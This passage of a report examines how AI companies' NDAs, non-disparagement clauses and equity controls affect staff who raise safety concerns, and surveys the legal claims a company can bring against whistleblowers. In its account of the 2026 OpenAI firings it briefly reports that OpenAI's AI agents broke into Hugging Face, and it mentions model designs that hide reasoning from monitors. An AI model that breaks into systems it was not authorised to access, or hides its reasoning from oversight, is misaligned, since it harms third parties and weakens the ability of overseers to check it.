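These changes removed most of the unequal treatment that former staff had complained about. But they were largely statements of policy, which a company can usually revise more easily than a contract. CNBC did not report that OpenAI had dropped the condition about complying with its policies. If that condition survived, OpenAI could still exclude one person for an alleged leak while treating former staff equally as a group.

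### The complaint to the SEC

The changes of May and June dealt with criticism and money. In July, The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC and followed it with a seven-page letter. They alleged that OpenAI had also illegally prohibited staff from warning regulators, and that its employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for those who did. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

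The agreements also allegedly required staff to give up their federal right to compensation as whistleblowers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The SEC can pay large awards to people whose information leads to a successful case. Such an award may be the only money available to offset the equity an employee risks by speaking out, so a waiver would give them even more financial reason to stay silent.

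The letter, dated 1 July and addressed to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the earlier agreements and to review the changes that OpenAI was apparently making. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to reporters, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping staff from making protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). Two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), also raised the exit clauses in a letter to Altman.

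The complaint's allegations and the senators' letters do not establish that OpenAI broke the law. No outcome is known. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public penalty would not show that the agency had cleared OpenAI.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The dispute led people to ask what other AI companies made their staff sign. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some earlier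 agreements were "unclear" on this point.

Another forum user disputed the word "unclear", telling McCandlish that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade people to mention the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish's next answer, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, did not deny that Anthropic had used confidential clauses. He repeated that people could now talk about them and said that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

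Neel Nanda, who later signed the open letter on the right to warn, had accepted one of these hidden clauses. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received a cash payment as part of his separation agreement. He had no equity that the company could threaten. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. When he asked Anthropic in 2024 to release him, it lifted both the non-disparagement and nondisclosure terms.

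Nanda's account supports Anthropic's claim that it bought silence with new money, but Nanda had no equity, so the account cannot show how the company treated people who did. An employee who refused Anthropic's terms on leaving lost a payment she had not yet received, whereas OpenAI told people that they could lose years of pay. The secrecy was similar at both companies. An outsider who noticed that few former Anthropic staff criticised the company before 2024 could not know how many had been paid to stay silent.

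### What changed after 2024, and what a listing changes

OpenAI's later share sales suggest that it kept its main promise to former staff. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that about 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares in December 2024. The new rules potentially allowed even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left and now helped run Anthropic, to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former staff were also among the planned sellers in the roughly $6 billion sale of 2025. These sales show how OpenAI treats former staff in general, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it accused of leaking.

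The amounts at stake have also grown. *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that staff could sell up to $30 million each in one OpenAI share sale, and that about 75 of the 600 sellers reached that limit. With sums this large, even a small chance of being excluded from a sale could make someone cautious about speaking out.

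OpenAI took longer to resolve the donation of equity. It had told staff that they would be able to give equity to charity after a sale to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. It opened the donation round to current and former staff about 18 months later, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). There is no sign that OpenAI meant the delay as a punishment, but people who had planned large gifts had to wait until the company opened the round.

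OpenAI still controlled these opportunities in the summer of 2026. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it was reportedly considering a delay. In August it turned to another tender offer, according to the business site CTech.

A stock market listing gives shareholders another way to sell, and because the company doesn't choose who can sell on the market, it can't exclude a critic. Google's staff have long been able to sell their vested shares this way, and two other frontier developers listed in 2026. *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February and listed on 12 June. Anthropic listed on 19 November.

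The change is gradual because existing shareholders normally accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing. SpaceX let most existing shareholders sell in stages, after earnings reports and on fixed dates, but locked Elon Musk's stake for 366 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic also chose a staggered schedule, and the dates published in its prospectus apply to current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Its seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

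A former Anthropic employee with 30,000 vested shares would hold $2.49 million in stock at the listing price of $83. If she qualifies for the staff schedule that IBTimes UK described, she could sell 3,000 shares on the first day for $249,000 and another 10,500 after the company's 2026 annual results, for $871,500 at the same price. She would have to wait to sell the rest, and the price could fall before then; it dipped to about $80 within days of the listing. But she would know the rules in advance, and she could pay a lawyer from the first sale without asking Anthropic for a place in a tender offer.

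Current staff gain less freedom because most must use the preset trading plans, which Mint says Anthropic adopted to reduce the risk of insider trading. American law generally allows people to set up such a plan only while they have no secret information that would matter to investors, so an evaluator who has just learned of a serious, undisclosed danger may be unable to start one. If she sells before reporting the danger, she could also be accused of insider trading.

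Even after a public listing, an employee whom Anthropic dismissed would normally lose her unvested equity. Holders of Anthropic's options had about $48 billion of paper gains on unvested options at the end of June 2026, based on filing figures that IBTimes UK reported.

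## What a company can sue a former employee for

An American AI company can bring five main claims against a former employee: breach of the NDA, misappropriation of trade secrets, breach of a non-disparagement clause, taking files or misusing its computers, and defamation. The company has to persuade a judge or an arbitrator, which it doesn't have to do to exclude her from a tender offer. But it can sue her whether or not she owns shares, and it can ask for an order that stops her from speaking.

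### Breach of the NDA

Breach of a confidentiality agreement is usually the easiest claim to prove. The company generally has to show that the employee signed the agreement, that it covered what she disclosed, and that the disclosure caused a loss. It doesn't have to show that a competitor could use the information or that she meant any harm.

The company must identify what was confidential. A company called Fuller tried to unmask the anonymous author of posts on a Yahoo message board, arguing that only an employee bound by an NDA could have known what the posts revealed. According to Stanford CIS (2007), a law school centre that took the author's side, the judges found that Fuller had not shown the information was confidential. It had pointed to a staff meeting without naming any confidential facts that people learned there. A former AI researcher who writes that her old team felt rushed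 could likewise argue that the company has not identified anything confidential, but she could not argue this if she published the failure rate from an internal test.

A court can order the employee, sometimes within days, to return documents and disclose nothing further. It can also award damages, though these may be hard to calculate. If customers leave after learning that a model is unsafe, the employee can argue that the model's flaws caused the loss. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, unless a contract or statute makes the loser pay.

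Her main defence is that enforcing the agreement would be against public policy. Trellis' *Non Disclosure Agreement California*, a legal research guide, cites *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), in which a broker-dealer's agreement with a customer barred disclosure to any regulator. The court held the agreement unenforceable. In less clear cases, California judges refuse to enforce the promise only if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

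Judge Cynthia Bashant applied this test in 2017 to Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego. Erhart had reported suspected wrongdoing to the bank's main regulator, and in 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times covered his allegations the next morning, the bank's share price fell sharply, and the bank countersued about a week later. The Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2020), a later order in the same case, summarizes how Bashant treated each thing Erhart allegedly did with the bank's information.

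| Erhart's alleged conduct | Could the bank enforce its NDA? |
|---|---|
| Reporting to the government | No |
| Taking the bank's files | Not if he reasonably needed them to support his allegations, which was a question for trial |
| Giving information to others for safekeeping | A question for trial |
| Giving information to the press | Yes, because the whistleblower statutes did not protect it |
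| Including information in his retaliation complaint | A question for trial |

Erhart denied leaking to the press, according to Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017). Courthouse News reported that Bashant also held that if the law lets an employee give documents to the government, the employer cannot get around that protection by suing him in tort (for a civil wrong other than breach of contract) over the same conduct.

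The ruling is encouraging for AI staff, but it came from one trial court and relied on statutes about financial fraud. National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud* cites, for example, the SEC rule against using NDAs to obstruct reports to that agency. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law would need to rely on a different public policy. SB 53 now provides one for the staff it covers because, as Harvard law student Ben Gantt explains, it bars companies from obstructing their protected disclosures, including through contracts.

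### Misappropriation of trade secrets

A trade secret claim is harder to prove but can cost the employee more. Under the federal statute (text published by WIPO), the company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the information has economic value because it is secret. Since 2016, that value has had to come from the information being unknown to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. Before then, the statute referred to the public instead.

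A bad test result may not qualify as a trade secret, as Wilson and colleagues pointed out. If the result shows which safeguards fail and why, the company can argue that rivals would gain by learning it. If secrecy is valuable only because the truth would alarm customers, the employee has a good argument that the result is not a trade secret, though she may still have to make that argument in litigation. Sonia Katyal writes in the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that most companies simply assert that their software is a trade secret, even when it may not qualify. Outsiders cannot check without seeing the code, and showing it to them could destroy the secret.

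The company must also prove misappropriation, which is broader than theft. An employee misappropriates a secret if she discloses it without consent, knowing she learned it under a duty of confidentiality, even if she doesn't sell it or use it herself.

A court can forbid further disclosure and award damages for the company's losses and for any unjust gain. If the former employee acted "willfully and maliciously", the court can add up to twice those damages, plus legal fees. On damages of $400,000, for example, she could owe up to another $800,000, for a total of $1.2 million before fees. If the company sued in bad faith, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

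In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order law enforcement officers to seize a former employee's laptop or drive before she knows about the case. The company must show, among other things, that she would probably evade an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court must normally hold a hearing within seven days, and she can sue for damages if the seizure was wrongful.

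California's trade secret law defines a trade secret similarly but also limits what else a company can sue for. It displaces most tort claims based on taking confidential business information, even if the information turns out not to be a trade secret. Bashant therefore rejected much of the bank's case for fraud, negligence, conversion (wrongfully taking someone's property) and disloyalty. She let some of those claims continue because Erhart had also taken customers' personal financial data, which the bank had a duty to protect. The law does not displace contract claims, so a California company that cannot prove its information was a trade secret can still sue under its NDA.

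### When taking a trade secret is a crime

Federal prosecutors have to prove much more about the employee's intentions than a company does. For ordinary trade secret theft, they must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the act would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, including for attempts and conspiracies.

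A researcher who gives a test result to a newspaper to warn the public would normally lack the first of these intentions. She would be in much more danger if she took training code to a competitor or sold information to investors who were betting against the company. BofI accused Erhart of helping such investors. It did so in a civil suit, but the accusation shows how an employer can present a disclosure as a scheme to make money.

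Economic espionage is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years. It covers anyone who knowingly takes or passes on a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, even if the benefit isn't economic. A prosecution over a sincere safety report to a foreign regulator, such as a British one, seems far-fetched, but the wording does not clearly exclude it. Anyone considering such a report would be wise to get legal advice before sending technical details abroad.

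### The federal immunity for reports to government

Congress created federal civil claims for trade secret owners in 2016, and in the same act it protected some whistleblowers from them. Senator Grassley said that the protection would prevent accusations of trade secret theft against people who were "responsibly exposing misconduct", as Katyal recounts. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives an individual immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if she meets three conditions:

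- She discloses the secret to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
- She does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
- She does so in confidence.

A whistleblower may include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she can share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. This immunity covers any "individual", so former employees qualify.

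The immunity does not cover a former employee who gives the secret to a reporter, because a reporter is neither an official nor her attorney. The immunity also requires her to disclose the secret in confidence, so it would not protect her even if she argued that she was informing officials "indirectly" because they read newspapers.

The second condition is harder for AI staff to meet. Bullock and Arnold's evaluator, for example, could not be sure that her company had broken any law. The immunity also covers state law, so a researcher in California could rely on it if she suspected a breach of SB 53, but not if her company had honestly followed a weak framework. A company could also use the word "solely" to dispute the immunity if the employee had a grudge or hoped for a reward.

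The immunity does not mention contract claims. If the company sues a former employee under its NDA, she needs the public policy defence or another statute, although a court that accepts her report as proper under trade secret law will probably be sympathetic. The immunity also does not mention foreign officials, so a report to a European regulator falls outside its wording.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in any agreement covering confidential information that they have signed or updated with an employee, contractor or consultant since May 2016, or refer in it to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover the extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal statute. In the example above, the most it could recover would fall from $1.2 million plus fees to $400,000. Anyone thinking of making a report therefore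 has reason to check whether their agreement contains the notice.

### Non-disparagement and defamation

To enforce a non-disparagement clause, the company has to prove that the former employee made an enforceable promise and that her statements broke it, but not that they were false. It may seek damages, a court order that she stop, or the return of money it paid for her silence. As with an NDA, its losses may be hard to prove.

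A former employee who has signed an agreement to stay silent cannot count on the constitutional right to free speech. In *Sanchez v. County of San Bernardino*, a California appeal court held that a confidentiality clause in a severance agreement waived any First Amendment right to disclose why the employee had left, according to FindLaw's summary of the case (2009). The county was the party trying to escape the clause, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an employee who signed one. Her better defences are that the company has released her, as OpenAI did with most former staff in 2024, or that enforcing the clause would suppress a disclosure the law protects.

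If she never signed such a clause, the company would have to sue for defamation, which is much harder to prove. It must show that she made a false statement of fact to other people, that the statement harmed its reputation, and that she was at least careless about the truth. A court would probably treat a famous AI company as a public figure, at least in a dispute about safety. The company would then have to prove that she knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. If the company wins, it can recover damages, but American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial.

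Truth is a complete defence to a defamation claim. An opinion is also normally safe if the former employee states the facts behind it and gets them right. For example, "The company is reckless, because its policy sets no limit on this danger" is safer than "I saw what they did, and they are reckless". The second sentence implies undisclosed facts that might be false. If they are true, it may reveal something her NDA covers.

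California also lets a defendant sued over speech on a public issue ask the judge to dismiss the claim early. The claim goes ahead only if the company shows that it will probably win. If the judge dismisses the claim, the defendant can recover her legal fees, so a company with a weak defamation claim could end up paying both sides' lawyers.

Employers can also defame whistleblowers. According to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower Sues Bank Employer*, the jury in Erhart's case found that the bank had defamed him in one of four statements and awarded him $500,000 for it.

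### Copied files and computer access

Employees who take documents face more claims than those who only describe them. *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (Taylor and Stein, 2019) describes, from the employer's side, a hypothetical company that has just begun investigating an allegation of lawbreaking. The next day, someone sees an employee carrying out duffle bags of documents, and the IT department finds that he has downloaded thousands more to a thumb drive. Section 1833(b) protects him only partially, because it covers disclosing a trade secret but does not mention collecting one, and it expressly does not excuse "unlawful access".

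A company can sue over copied files for breach of the NDA or of a promise to return documents. It can also claim that the employee violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 502 of California's Penal Code. The federal claim requires showing that she accessed data without authorisation, and the California claim requires showing that she knowingly accessed data and took or used it without permission. The Supreme Court narrowed the federal act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't violate it merely by misusing files they were entitled to open. The ruling helps an evaluator who copied logs from her own project, but not someone who logged in with a colleague's password or used an old account after she left.

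The main defence of a former employee sued for taking documents is that she reasonably needed them to report wrongdoing. Courts look closely at how many she took, as in the case of Mary Cafasso, who was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a military technology company. Cafasso believed that the company was hiding inventions that the government had a right to use. When she learned that she was losing her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She testified that she looked only at file names and, when something seemed relevant, "just grabbed the whole folder". The files included conversations with company lawyers, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

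In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of Cafasso's fraud case and a judgment that she had broken her NDA by taking company documents. She also had to pay some of the company's legal fees. Judge Gould, writing for the court, saw "some merit" in a public policy exception to such agreements but did not decide whether one exists. Even if it did, he wrote, an employee would have to explain why she reasonably needed the documents, and Cafasso had refused to say which of them supported her case. Her contact with government investigators did not excuse taking so many documents.

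Erhart was careless too, but he won. He sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, copied files to a USB drive and used his girlfriend's computer to open some of them, according to Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017). He kept papers in a bag buried in his closet. After giving documents to the regulator, he also deleted emails and files from his work laptop to make his actions harder for the bank to trace, according to the *Erhart Order* (2016), and the bank used the deletions against him.

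Bashant allowed Erhart to argue that he was justified in taking the documents, but he had to show that taking them was reasonably necessary. Berger Montague (2017), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, explained that she recognised an employee may need to copy documents before the employer can destroy them. She also weighed the bank's interest in protecting trade secrets, customers' data and personnel records, according to Littler, a firm that represents employers. In 2022 the jury rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims and awarded Erhart $1.5 million in total.

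The two cases are fairly consistent. Cafasso took whole folders without reading the files and never said which ones she needed, while Erhart could connect at least some of his documents to specific concerns. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit decision upholding Erhart's award, *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), was unpublished and so is not binding precedent either. The Ninth Circuit had still not settled whether a public policy exception protects people who take documents.

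An executive can also sue in his own name. Gregory Garrabrants, the bank's chief executive, sued Erhart separately in state court over personal information in the documents that Erhart had copied and sent to regulators. The jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502 for invasion of privacy, receiving stolen property and unauthorised computer access, and the trial court ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million of Garrabrants's legal fees. Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024) reports that an appeal court reversed the judgment in 2023 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly.

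### One researcher, four disclosures

Suppose a safety researcher in California signed an ordinary NDA when she joined an AI company and signed nothing when she left. She knows that a newly released model's safeguards failed an unpublished test, although the company told the public they had passed.

If she says publicly that the company is reckless, her exposure is low. She never promised not to criticise it, and "reckless" is an opinion she can support with public facts. Her exposure would be moderate if she had signed a non-disparagement clause, because the company would no longer need to prove she was wrong. It would also rise if she hinted at the secret test.

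Describing the result to a state or federal regulator is also low risk if she does it in confidence. The company appears to have misled the public about danger, so she can say that she suspects a violation of law and claim the immunity. She also has a strong public policy defence to an NDA claim. If the company had said nothing false and broken no rule, her risk would be moderate. She would have to argue that the result is not a trade secret and that the public interest in reporting a danger outweighs her contract. The immunity lets her show the result to a lawyer first to report a suspected violation, and the lawyer could help her describe the result as one.

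Giving the same result to a reporter puts her at high risk. The company can prove that she signed the NDA and that the result was unpublished, so its main difficulty would be showing how much the disclosure cost it. Bashant's ruling suggests that whistleblower statutes would not help her. The company might add a trade secret claim, and the immunity would not apply. A court might hesitate to order a newspaper not to publish, but it could order her to give the reporter nothing more. Prosecution seems unlikely unless someone stood to profit. Staying anonymous might prevent a lawsuit, but it would not be a defence if the company identified her.

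If she hands over internal files, her legal risk depends on what she took and who receives it. Giving a regulator the 12-page report on the failed test would carry moderate risk, because she probably broke her promise to return company documents but can explain why she needed this one. Giving the regulator her whole project folder, including training code and colleagues' personal data, would carry high risk and make her case more like Cafasso's. Giving any of the files to a reporter would be riskiest, because the company could sue her for both taking and disclosing them. If she got the files by logging in after her last day, she might also have committed a computer crime, no matter who received them.

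Instead of copying a document that proves her claim, a whistleblower can more safely tell the regulator exactly which document it is and where the company keeps it. An agency with the power to demand documents can then get it from the company. This works less well if the agency lacks that power or the company destroys the document first.

### What it costs to defend a suit

Erhart's case gives some idea of what defending against a company's claims costs. In 2023 the court ordered the bank to pay him $2.4 million for his legal fees, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*. That covered years of litigation over his own claims as well as the bank's, so defending the counterclaims alone would have cost less. The $1.3 million fee award to Garrabrants is another rough guide, though it went to the plaintiff and followed a full trial. A researcher who got a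 weak claim dismissed early would probably spend far less.

Erhart's award did not cover all his losses. The court penalized him for failing to disclose required information before trial by barring him from seeking lost wages and benefits, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2023). He could claim only for emotional distress, damage to his reputation and punitive damages, and the jury could not agree on punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the $1.5 million award in February 2025, more than nine years after he sued, as Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025) reported. That July the bank asked the Supreme Court to throw it out, according to Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (2025).

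A former employee who defends herself against a company's suit without bringing claims of her own may be worse off financially than Erhart, who recovered his legal fees after winning claims under whistleblower statutes. She would recover hers only if a contract or statute required the company to pay them. Whistleblowers' lawyers often accept a share of the eventual award instead of an hourly fee, but a successful defence produces no award to share.

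### How arbitration changes the cost and publicity

Arbitration can reduce legal costs. OpenAI's agreement requires the company to pay the arbitrator and limits how many witnesses each side can question before the hearing, which saves lawyers' time. But a former employee normally still has to pay her own lawyer, and the limit may stop her from questioning the colleagues who could confirm that the company ignored a test.

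An arbitrator's mistake is also much harder to correct than a court's, because courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, which normally do not include getting the law wrong. Erhart escaped the $1.3 million fee order because an appeal court found a legal error in the jury instructions. If an arbitrator had ordered him to pay that sum because of a similar error, he would probably have had to pay it.

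A former employee can be required to go to arbitration first even to challenge the NDA itself. Jessica Denson sued Donald Trump's presidential campaign, her former employer, for sex discrimination and retaliation, and the campaign used her NDA to demand private arbitration. She then asked a federal court to void the agreement, but the court sent that dispute to arbitration too, according to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' organisation. The association discusses her case as part of a trend in which some courts have started to strike down confidentiality agreements.

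Arbitration hearings are normally private, which helps a former employee who does not want future employers to read the accusations against her. Privacy also makes it easier for a company to seek damages from her, with much less fear of publicity. A public lawsuit over a safety warning would give reporters reason to ask what the company was hiding, and its filings might have to describe the test. If the company asks a court for an urgent order to stop a disclosure, though, at least the existence of the dispute will usually become public.

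## What has happened to insiders who spoke out

Several people have lost their jobs at frontier AI companies after raising safety concerns, but no frontier AI company appears to have sued a former employee over a safety warning. When companies have explained these dismissals, they have given reasons other than the warning, usually mishandling of confidential information. Outsiders can rarely check whether those were the real reasons.

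### Dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, OpenAI formally warned him for doing so and later told him that the memo was one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his firing.

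Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he sent a document outside the company, which gave OpenAI a reason to act regardless of his memo. An employer can use such a breach as a pretext for removing a critic, but it might also punish the same breach without that motive. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025, though few dismissed researchers could raise that much money.

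In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its work on product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she said was absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her case suggests that raising a concern inside the company does not guarantee job security. But the accusation concerns her treatment of a colleague, and outsiders have even less evidence to judge it by than they do in a dispute about a leaked document.

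OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Balesni had been arguing inside OpenAI against new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

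The fullest account of the firings is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

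OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers say that nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled, and the reasons they heard differed:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
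- Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang heard that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

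OpenAI had a plausible reason to investigate. AI companies guard their model designs closely. Anthropic, for example, has offered METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, but tells employees not to share model designs with them. OpenAI may also have been more nervous than usual because, according to The Free Press Journal, authorities had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meetings. The company had not approved the use of Signal, and investigators cannot read messages that have deleted themselves.

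Korbak says that people across Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as a basic security measure. OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, and later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters, and METR has since hired him, which it probably would not have done if it thought he was the leaker.

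On this evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the researchers broke a serious rule. OpenAI might have fired them out of fear while hunting for a leak, without meaning to punish their views on safety. Balesni said that part of him wished the explanation was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep. Even then, other staff would have reason to worry, because anyone whose job includes talking to outside auditors will be an early suspect when secrets reach the press, and will have more conversations to account for than a colleague who doesn't talk to outsiders.

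Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November.

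### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has taken his dispute to court, so his allegations are unusually specific. He joined in 2024 and soon led work on the research tools for post-training, the stage after initial training when developers shape a model's behaviour. According to his complaint, he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, including encouraging discrimination and spreading weapons of mass destruction. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that he accuses his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, of ignoring Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing.

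Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* gives further details from the complaint. Ba allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim also accuses him of misrepresenting measurements to avoid an audit that European rules required, and says Musk eventually had to intervene. In mid-September 2025, as Kim was about to present his safety findings to the company's leaders, Ba allegedly called him into his office and told him they should go their separate ways.

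Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX went public. He seeks compensation and punitive damages for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Neither company commented when journalists first reported the suit, and no ruling or settlement is known. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

If Kim's account is right, his case is a clearer example of retaliation than the OpenAI disputes. He says he raised his concerns with colleagues and managers, so on the facts now public, xAI cannot easily say it fired him for leaking. The timing also supports his claim, though xAI may show that it had already planned to dismiss him for another reason. His complaint suggests that a senior engineer can lose his job even when he is asking for what the chief executive has said he wants. An immediate supervisor usually has more influence over an employee's daily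 work than a distant executive does, and may have more to lose from what the employee reports.

Kim waited almost nine months to sue. Shortly before he did, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, named him president, so he had a new job in a field that values what he did. An engineer who wanted to work for another AI developer might have judged a public lawsuit much riskier for her career.

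### Critics who faced no known reprisal

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards AI that improves itself and surpasses human abilities. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. There is no sign that Anthropic took action against any of the three. Within days, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

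Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned, because he had worked there for only four months and staff must stay for six before any equity vests, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He would have lost it even if he had kept quiet. He still owned OpenAI equity while he was criticising OpenAI, and he may need a place in the company's tender offers to sell it, which makes his case useful to follow.

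His experience is less informative about people with secrets to reveal. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about where pressure to race would lead. A warning like this doesn't expose internal documents or accuse anyone of a particular act. Anthropic would have had little to sue over, and any attempt to punish him would have drawn more attention to the posts.

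Twelve former OpenAI staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, went further and opposed the company in court. In April 2025 they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They drew on what they had seen while working there to argue that the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI should keep that control. They signed by name, and their argument supported a rival who was trying to stop the company's reorganisation. A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026. OpenAI is not known to have retaliated against any of the twelve, though most were probably already free of their non-disparagement clauses when they signed the brief.

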